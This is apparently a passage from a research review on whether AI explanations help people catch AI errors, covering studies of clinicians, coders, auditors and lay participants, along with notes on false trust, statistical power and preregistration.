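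Larger reviews have the same gap. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites one study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, and another in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Because these figures come from different studies, they can't be combined to calculate errors caught per hour.

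For code, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used screen recordings instead of asking people to estimate their time. On 44 recorded tasks, experienced developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which includes both finding problems and fixing them. 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, but the recordings don't show how many errors they missed.

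Other evidence on code relies on self-reports. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers on average reported spending less time on every task except reviewing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 people to rank eight review activities by how much time they take. Running or trying out the code ranked higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while writing feedback ranked lower. A ranking can't show whether total review time went up or down.

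Some people make little use of explanations when they check code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of researchers checked AI-written code by running it, 19.4% by reading it and 2.8% by asking the AI to explain it. A controlled study should therefore let participants run the code in every arm. Otherwise, it would measure how much explanations help people who can't use their usual method, and would probably exaggerate the value of explanations.

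### Searching for unknown failures

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) studied open-ended audits in which one language model helps people test another. Its tool, AdaTest++, lets an auditor generate test cases with plain-language requests such as "Write sentences about friendship". The tool runs these tests on the system being audited, and the auditor marks each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure". The auditor can also ask for variations on saved tests and sort the results into topics.

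Six practitioners from a technology company, including software engineers and project managers, each used the tool for 30 minutes. Three audited a commercial sentiment classifier for bias based on identity. The classifier had, for example, labelled "I am a garbage collector" as negative. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3, now a very old model.

The six participants found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. Rastogi and colleagues compare this with 0.2 to 0.5 in earlier user studies of a method called CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with the original AdaTest. People in those studies had a specific topic and a set of tests to start from, which made the search easier. All six participants in the new study used the tool throughout, so the study can't show how much it helped.

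Failures per minute is also easy to inflate. If a model labels a sentence about a humble job as negative, an auditor can ask for 20 similar sentences and may record 20 failures with the same cause. On the sentiment task, participants found an average of 27.6 failures each, 11.6 of them from the feature that generates variations on saved tests. Variations help show how far a problem extends, but researchers should count them separately from new problems.

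Researchers can estimate how many failures auditors missed from how much their findings overlap. In one study, participants created 27 topics of their own and only two overlapped, which suggests they had found only a fraction of the failures. Suppose two auditors search independently, one finding ten distinct failures and the other twelve, with three in common. The second has found 30% of the first one's failures. If she has also found 30% of all failures, there are about 40 in total. That is probably an underestimate, because both auditors are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones.

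An open search usually has no answer key, so the auditor decides what counts as a failure. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, the bot's claim that there is "no scientific proof" that the Earth is round is plainly false. The study also counts the bot's answer that the best band is probably Radiohead as a failure, because it may be a sign of bias towards Western culture. Participants marked an average of 6.3 of the bot's answers as "not sure", often because the question had no single right answer. To compare auditors who have access to the model's explanations with auditors who do not, researchers could ask independent raters to judge each failure and score how serious it is, without knowing which group it came from.

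## Overtrust in fluent explanations

A language model can justify a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people rate how well a model's responses justified its answers. When a response included an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and wrong ones 5.51. With neither an explanation nor sources, both averaged below 3. Readers who can't tell good reasons from bad ones may come to overtrust the AI, placing more confidence in its answers than its accuracy justifies.

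### What might cause overtrust

People may think an AI is more competent because it explains its recommendations. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help, some of whom saw feature-based explanations. The explanations directly made people less likely to replace a right answer with the AI's wrong one. But they also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who saw it that way gave up right answers more often. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not these beliefs, so people may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it.

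People may also overtrust explanations because they mistake ease of reading for truth. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to assess an explanation rely on superficial cues such as fluency. Developers often train language models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. This training may therefore make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

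In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that overreliance results from a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the answer.

| Proposed cause | Effect of adding an explanation to a wrong answer | What the effect should depend on |
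|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | More people accept it | Whether there is an explanation, and hardly at all on its content |
| Ease of reading | More people accept it | How smoothly the text reads |
| Cost of checking | No change, or fewer people accept it if the explanation makes errors easier to find | The effort of checking and the reward for being right |

A study could separate these causes by adding a sham explanation, a clumsily worded version of the real one, and a version that makes errors easier to spot. If the sham raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, that suggests people respond to the mere presence of reasons. If the clumsy version raises acceptance less than the real one does, fluency probably matters.

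In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 participants to rate six job applicants using CVs and an AI's suitability scores, three of which were 40% too low. Explanations kept participants' ratings closer to the wrong scores but made little difference when the scores were accurate. The effort of checking doesn't easily explain the effect on wrong scores, because people who were only saving effort should not have given those scores more weight when an explanation was added. The small effect on accurate scores is less informative, because a person's own rating would often have been close to an accurate score anyway.

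### Exam answers that people couldn't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not verify the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates. They gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged the correctness of eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

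There were five arms of 25 people:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, of up to 250 words
- the answer with one-sided reasons, written by a model that had to argue that the answer was correct even when it wasn't
- the answer with reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

The main measure is what Palod and colleagues call false trust:

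false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Overreliance and false trust both count the wrong answers people accept, but overreliance divides that count by all wrong answers, while false trust divides it by all accepted answers. An explanation can therefore raise overreliance and lower false trust if it makes people accept many more right answers and a few more wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also report precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accept. Because exactly half of the answers were wrong, these two figures are enough to calculate overreliance:

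share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With no explanation, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The table shows the result for each arm, along with d-prime (the measure of discrimination) and the threshold for accepting an answer, both calculated from the acceptance rates. A lower threshold means people accept answers more readily.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | d-prime | Threshold |
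|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| One-sided reasons | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues also report acceptance rates directly, and for wrong answers these are within about a point of the calculated ones.

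### How the measure shapes the conclusion

By Palod and colleagues' own definition, false trust was highest with no explanation, and every kind of explanation lowered it. Yet they write that reasoning traces and one-sided reasons "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation. They suggest that the baseline was high because participants knew too little to judge an answer alone, but participants in the other groups had the same limited knowledge.

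The conclusion fits overreliance better. People accepted wrong answers about five percentage points more often with one-sided reasons than with no explanation. For full traces, the calculated increase is only about two points, and the directly reported rates show no increase (54.0% against 54.2%).

Palod and colleagues also conclude that only explanations giving reasons for and against improve people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They argue that, compared with no explanation, only these led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But the summaries also pass this test, and the full traces pass it by 0.2 points on the directly reported rates. An explanation can also fail the test because it makes people readier to accept answers in general, even if it makes them better at telling which are right.

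D-prime measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, separately from their threshold for accepting an answer. It was at least as high with full traces (0.58) as with reasons for and against (0.54). The two conditions differed mainly in threshold, since traces made people more willing to accept answers, while reasons for and against left them about as willing as they were without an explanation. Adding counterarguments to one-sided reasons also seems to have mainly changed the threshold, which returned almost to its baseline, while d-prime rose only from 0.46 to 0.54.

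The better type of explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half the AI's answers were wrong, participants judged them equally accurately with full traces and with reasons for and against. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge about 70% of answers correctly with full traces and 65% with reasons for and against. If the AI were usually wrong, they would do better with reasons for and against. Someone who cares mainly about catching errors could still prefer reasons for and against at either error rate.

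All of these differences are uncertain. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with full traces or two-sided reasons than with no explanation, but even if every judgment is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 17 points. The evidence is strongest that people accepted more right answers with traces or one-sided reasons, but even those intervals only just exclude zero. The experiment is too small to show whether any kind of explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, or which kind helps most.

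The results also give little support to the idea that ease of reading causes overtrust. A summary should be easier to read than a raw trace full of second thoughts, but people accepted only 58.5% of all answers with a summary and 64.5% with the full trace. However, the traces were much longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise confidence. A better test would compare a raw trace with a polished version of the same length.

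Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided reasons and 56.5% of the traces, even though a separate model had written the one-sided reasons after the AI answered. This is another case of people feeling they understand a system when they may not.

These ratings went with very different decisions. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The published rates imply that the AI was right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. People's impressions of the traces therefore contained a little information about which answers were right, but they acted as if they contained a lot. (Some people may instead have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.)

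### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues' participants each answered eight yes/no or either/or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Some of its responses came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. (Echidnas lay eggs too.)

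| What came with the answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions for which the wrong answer was usually the one people already believed. The experiment is therefore a hard test of whether people can catch errors, and it probably overstates how often they would follow wrong answers to ordinary questions.

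Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as the accounts based on competence and fluency predict. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When there were no sources, 71.4% of people wrote a follow-up question after a right answer without an explanation, compared with 28.2% after a right answer with one. A satisfying explanation can therefore stop people from looking further, and a study that measured only their final answers would not detect this.

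Sources led people to follow the AI's right answers more often and its wrong ones less often. But participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. Part of the gap between the first two groups may be because careful people are more likely to click.

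The low click rate fits the idea that people avoid checking when it takes too much time or effort. Questions on which people opened a source took 2.11 minutes on average, about twice as long as the others, and participants received $3.75 regardless of how well they did. The sources were also unusually good: the researchers found that all of them were real and relevant. The benefit could disappear if links were invented or irrelevant.

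Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't (P = 0.002). The rate was about 73% with no explanation, so a contradiction more than cancelled an explanation's persuasive effect.

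The contradictions came from three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, about seven in ten people gave an answer that contradicted the text they were shown. Noticing that 213 is about half of 430 takes a few seconds, so the effort of checking can't fully explain these answers unless many people didn't read the explanation closely enough to see that there was something to check.

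### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that explanations can help people a great deal. Eighty science and engineering students, 20 in each arm, answered ten questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model answered correctly and four that it got wrong.

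| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's stated probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants who saw the language model's explanations were 24 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its answers, and they were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. They followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, so they can't simply have become more willing to accept the AI's answers. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

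"Corrected" means a person rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. With four options, a person can also reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so overreliance with the model's explanations may have been lower than 52.5%. The evidence on corrected errors is weaker than the evidence on accuracy because it comes from only four questions. The paper reports identical test statistics for the two measures, which may be a copying error.

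The content of the explanations probably matters here. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options in a sentence or two, not just to defend its choice. If participants saw all four comments, as the description suggests, the explanations were closer to the reasons for and against in Palod and colleagues' study than to the one-sided reasons in that study. When the model chose the wrong option, participants could then compare its comment on that option with its comment on the right one.

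This may also explain why the result differs from that of the earlier law-school experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations brought no significant gain overall. Cohen and colleagues used that experiment's expert explanations in one arm of their study and found them much less useful than the new model's. But the LSAT study doesn't vary the number of options explained, so the difference could instead come from the quality of the model's writing or reasoning.

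Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation (P = 0.010), even though accuracy did not improve.

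Another 100 students took part in a version with separate arms. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and 53.5% to 60.5% in the four arms with it, which did not differ significantly. With the language model's explanations, people followed 84.2% of right advice and corrected 16.2% of wrong advice. With the probability of each option, they followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.055 across all four arms). The two arms also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised neural network, so the errors may have been easier to spot in one arm than in the other.

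Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, because readers have to translate an explanation about shapes back into a picture. Their experiments can't test this, since the two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied how much effort checking took. Their participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

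The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong answers with the highlighted path as with the answer alone. In large mazes, the path clearly reduced overreliance. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than solving it, whereas a small maze is easy to solve without help. The researchers had expected the path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't, so an explanation may need to save a lot of effort before people use it to check answers.

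Written directions such as "left, up, right" then replaced the highlighted path. The directions contained the same information but took much more effort to follow, and people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path. In an exploratory comparison, overreliance with the directions was no different from overreliance with the answer alone. This counts against the idea that an explanation persuades people simply by being present. However, participants had practised with feedback and already seen the AI make mistakes, which may have made them less likely to take an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

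A small follow-up study made the errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject answers they know to be wrong, but few real systems could offer such an explanation, because a system that could detect where its path crossed a wall could usually correct the answer itself.

In an experiment with 114 people and large mazes, overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In another, 76 people could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer for doing it with an explanation. They gave up more credits when the explanation saved them more effort, about 17 more in medium mazes than in small ones and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

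### Whether an explanation must let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Knowing how a system reached its answer isn't enough. Suppose an AI's answer is that 391 is not prime. If the explanation is that 391 equals 17 × 23, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication. A heat map over the digits might accurately show which ones influenced the system, but the reader would still have to find the factors herself.

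They conclude that explanations have limited prospects because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method. No explanation can let a loan officer verify today that a borrower will miss a payment next year. They also distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the AI was a sensible policy. Guo and colleagues' comparison with an ideal decision-maker is strategy-graded.

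The maze experiments fit this argument best, though they show that verification also has to be easy enough for people to do it. The written directions allowed people to verify the answer but didn't help.

In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations that only restated the case for an answer increased acceptance, while links to sources, which people could check, improved accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly slightly more often with links than without them, even if they didn't open any (24.2% against 19.5%). The difference may be chance, or people may have learned something from the links themselves. If it is real, not all of the benefit came from checking the sources.

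Palod and colleagues' experiment is a harder case because they designed it to prevent verification. Fok and Weld's argument implies that explanations shouldn't improve discrimination under those conditions, but d-prime was higher in all four arms with explanations. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with reasons for and against, and 58.9% with full traces. These differences are too uncertain to refute the argument, but they suggest that explanations could help in another way. A reader who can't follow the algebra may still notice hesitation or repeated changes of direction in a trace, which could be evidence that the answer is wrong.

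Whether that would contradict Fok and Weld depends on what counts as verification. If verification means establishing that an answer is right, their claim is too strong, because weaker clues can also help. If it includes any evidence about whether the answer is right, their claim is true but uninformative, since an explanation could hardly improve decisions in any other way.

Ease of checking may explain the LSAT result, but nobody measured the effort of checking in either the LSAT task or the visual puzzle. Readers can compare a short comment on each option with the passage, which probably takes less effort than analysing four options from scratch. A verbal account of a visual puzzle is harder to check. If researchers call an explanation verifiable only once they know that it helped, no result could count against the theory that verifiable explanations help.

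Researchers can avoid this by first running a pilot study to measure how hard the AI's answers are to check. One group could solve the cases alone while another uses the explanations to check the AI's answers, with both groups paid well for accuracy. If checking takes nearly as long as solving, or people can't do it reliably, the theory predicts that the explanation won't reduce overreliance in the main study. If checking is quick and reliable in the pilot but people still accept wrong answers in the main study, the explanation's fluency or apparent competence becomes a more likely cause, provided that the reward for being right is large enough to make checking worthwhile.

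## Studies with domain professionals and how far they generalise

Most experiments on reliance use people without domain expertise, including 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The results may not apply to professionals, who know the subject, have their own working habits and face real consequences for mistakes. A radiologist, for example, can often check a claim about a scan, while a high-school graduate can't check the answer to a very hard physics problem.

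Professionals can compare an explanation with what they already know. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to worsen. Ten said that a SHAP explanation matched their own reasoning. One doctor, for example, had also expected the blood marker NT-proBNP to matter most. An explanation that contradicts a doctor's experience can alert her to a mistake, but one that agrees with it is weaker evidence that the prediction is right, because a model can rely on the right marker and still be wrong about the patient.

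Habits can protect professionals from bad advice or stop them from using good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with either their usual resources plus GPT-4 or their usual resources alone. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible reason the physicians didn't benefit more from GPT-4 is that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this.

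Consequences could also push people towards accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Most studies with professionals can't measure this effect because the cases are simulated or historical and no patient depends on the answer.

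### A biased model with heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a systematically flawed model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

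Each clinician first judged two patients without AI. They then judged three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
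| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The data don't quite establish this, since a benefit of 7 points, which the interval includes, would undo more than half of the harm. But the heat maps very probably did not protect clinicians fully, because accuracy with them was still clearly below the baseline.

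The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps contained evidence of this bias because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. In one example, the heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

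To use this clue, a clinician has to know that the highlights show what the model relied on, and infer that a model relying on bones is probably not detecting a lung infection. Medical training helps with only part of this. Researchers could test whether clinicians understood the flaw by asking them to predict the model's output for a younger patient with a similar illness. This would distinguish clinicians who missed the bias from those who noticed it and still followed the model.

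### Experience and training

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by an AI, but no explanation. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

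| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the AI was wrong, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow the suggestion than the other two groups.

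These figures don't show how much harm the wrong advice did. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without AI, right advice raised their score by 17 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 20. If they would have rated 80% correctly, wrong advice caused nearly all of the difference between the two scores.

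Sánchez describes a smaller study that did include this comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI hadn't marked these cancers, so even a good explanation of its marks would have given readers nothing to check. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

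Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. One group received the model's unmodified suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Sánchez reports that the second group reasoned less accurately.

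The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm by a lot or not at all. It also compared faulty advice with error-free advice rather than with no advice, so the difference combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, as in the mammography experiment. Both experiments show that professionals can follow wrong advice in their own field. Neither compared advice with and without an explanation, so they don't show whether an explanation makes this more likely.

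### The evidence in medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They rated only eight (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, meaning the methods were unlikely to have distorted the results. (Their figures for low, moderate and high risk total 52, so at least one is slightly off.) The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk.

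In the review, explanations improved clinicians' understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI predictions. Two of these found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

The count of improved decisions probably exaggerates the value of explanations. It includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, rose to 87.7% after they saw an AI's prediction, and reached 88.5% after they also saw a heat map. The review lists the whole six-point rise as a positive effect, but most of it came from the prediction alone. The heat maps added about seven correct decisions out of 875, a gain that was not statistically significant. Almost a third (31%) of the changes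 neurosurgeons made because of the heat maps were incorrect.

Two of the other low-risk studies were less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand, left trust unchanged and lowered diagnostic accuracy. In the other, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with heat maps during their normal work on chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

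Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations, such as similar cases and counterfactuals, have the most consistently positive results. Their strongest evidence is a randomised study with 118 participants, in which counterfactual images did better than two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they note that the participants were not experts, so the results may not apply to clinicians. Two studies found better diagnostic accuracy with similar cases or opposing explanations, but they had only 16 and 10 clinicians. Example-based explanations look promising, but the evidence that they improve professionals' decisions is thin.

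In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made a total of 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made them less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because its researchers had designed the explanations by hand.

### How many professionals a study needs

Studies with ten clinicians can detect only very large effects. Suppose researchers compare the average accuracy of two arms with *n* people in each, and that accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of *s*. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is roughly:

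detectable difference = 2.8 × *s* × √(2 / *n*)

"Reliably" here means that a real difference of this size would be statistically significant in 80% of studies. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

With a standard deviation of 12 points and 25 people per arm, this gives 2.8 × 12 × √(2/25) = 9.5 points, or about 10 after a small correction because the standard deviation is estimated from the data.

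| People per arm | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 11 | 15 points |
| 25 | 10 points |
| 50 | 7 points |
| 90 | 5 points |
| 250 | 3 points |

The first row matches a small trial of AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), which had 11 physicians in each arm. The second row is close to Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, which had 23 to 30 radiologists per arm. A standard deviation of 12 is plausible, but in Dratsch and colleagues' study it ranged from 4 to 14 points depending on the radiologists' experience and whether the AI was right. Using a standard deviation of 6 instead would halve every figure in the table.

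If the true effect of an explanation is 5 points, a study with 25 people per arm has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. Any significant difference it does find will exaggerate the effect, because a difference must be nearly 7 points or more to be significant in a study of this size. Published results from small studies can therefore make a modest benefit look impressive.

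Some of the variation between people arises because each person judges only a few cases. The score of someone who gets 80% of cases right in the long run will vary by about 9 points from one set of 20 cases to the next. Under the assumptions above, giving each person 40 cases rather than 20 would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 10 points to 8. Doubling the number of people to 50 per arm instead would reduce it to 7.

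A within-subjects study in which 25 radiologists each read 20 cases with explanations and 20 comparable cases without them could detect a difference of about 7 points. It would need half as many radiologists as a study with two arms of 25.

### Treating both people and cases as samples

A study in which 25 people per arm each judge 20 cases produces 500 judgments per arm, but the judgments are not independent. A careful radiologist will tend to be right on many cases, and an obvious tumour will be easy for nearly everyone. An analysis that treats the judgments as independent will usually report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

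Most researchers want to draw conclusions about other radiologists and other scans, not just the ones in the study. They then have to allow for the possibility that an explanation helps on some cases and misleads on others. If its effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of *t*, and everyone sees the same *k* cases, the uncertainty in the average effect is roughly:

standard error = √(2*s*² / *n* + *t*² / *k*)

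The first term falls as researchers recruit more people, but the second falls only as they add cases. With *s* = 12, *n* = 25, *t* = 20 and *k* = 20, the standard error is 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either side of the estimate. With 1,000 people per arm, it would still extend about 9 points either side, because the researchers would know the explanation's effect on these 20 cases very precisely but would still be much less certain of its effect on others.

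The problem is worse for overreliance. With four wrong AI answers and the same variation between cases, the second term alone gives a standard error of 10 points. The trial with AI-trained physicians had three cases with faulty advice. That may be enough to show that such errors can mislead physicians, but not to estimate how often other errors would.

Researchers can account for variation among people and among cases with a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats both as random samples and lets the effect of the explanation differ between cases. The model can't correct for a biased choice of cases. If researchers pick scans because the heat maps look informative, the results won't apply to a normal day's scans. It would be better to draw cases at random from real work, adding more that the AI got wrong if necessary.

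### What preregistration prevents

Researchers studying explanations can measure accuracy, time, confidence, trust, overreliance and other outcomes. They can also analyse beginners separately, exclude people who answered too quickly, or divide the cases by difficulty. If an explanation has no effect and they run ten independent tests, the chance that at least one has a P value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They may then sincerely believe that the successful test was always the most sensible one.

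Preregistration commits researchers to a main outcome, a sample size and exclusion rules before they see the results. In the later experiment with fraud analysts, the arm with the highest accuracy also lost the most money, so the choice of main outcome could determine which display came out best. Researchers can still explore other outcomes, but readers will know which analyses were added later.

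Readers should check what researchers registered and when. The registry entry for *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a trial of AI-trained physicians, gives planned dates of 20 May to 15 July 2025. The protocol and statistical analysis plan are dated 28 May, eight days after the planned start but well before the planned end, so the plan could still have constrained the analysis if nobody had looked at the results by then.

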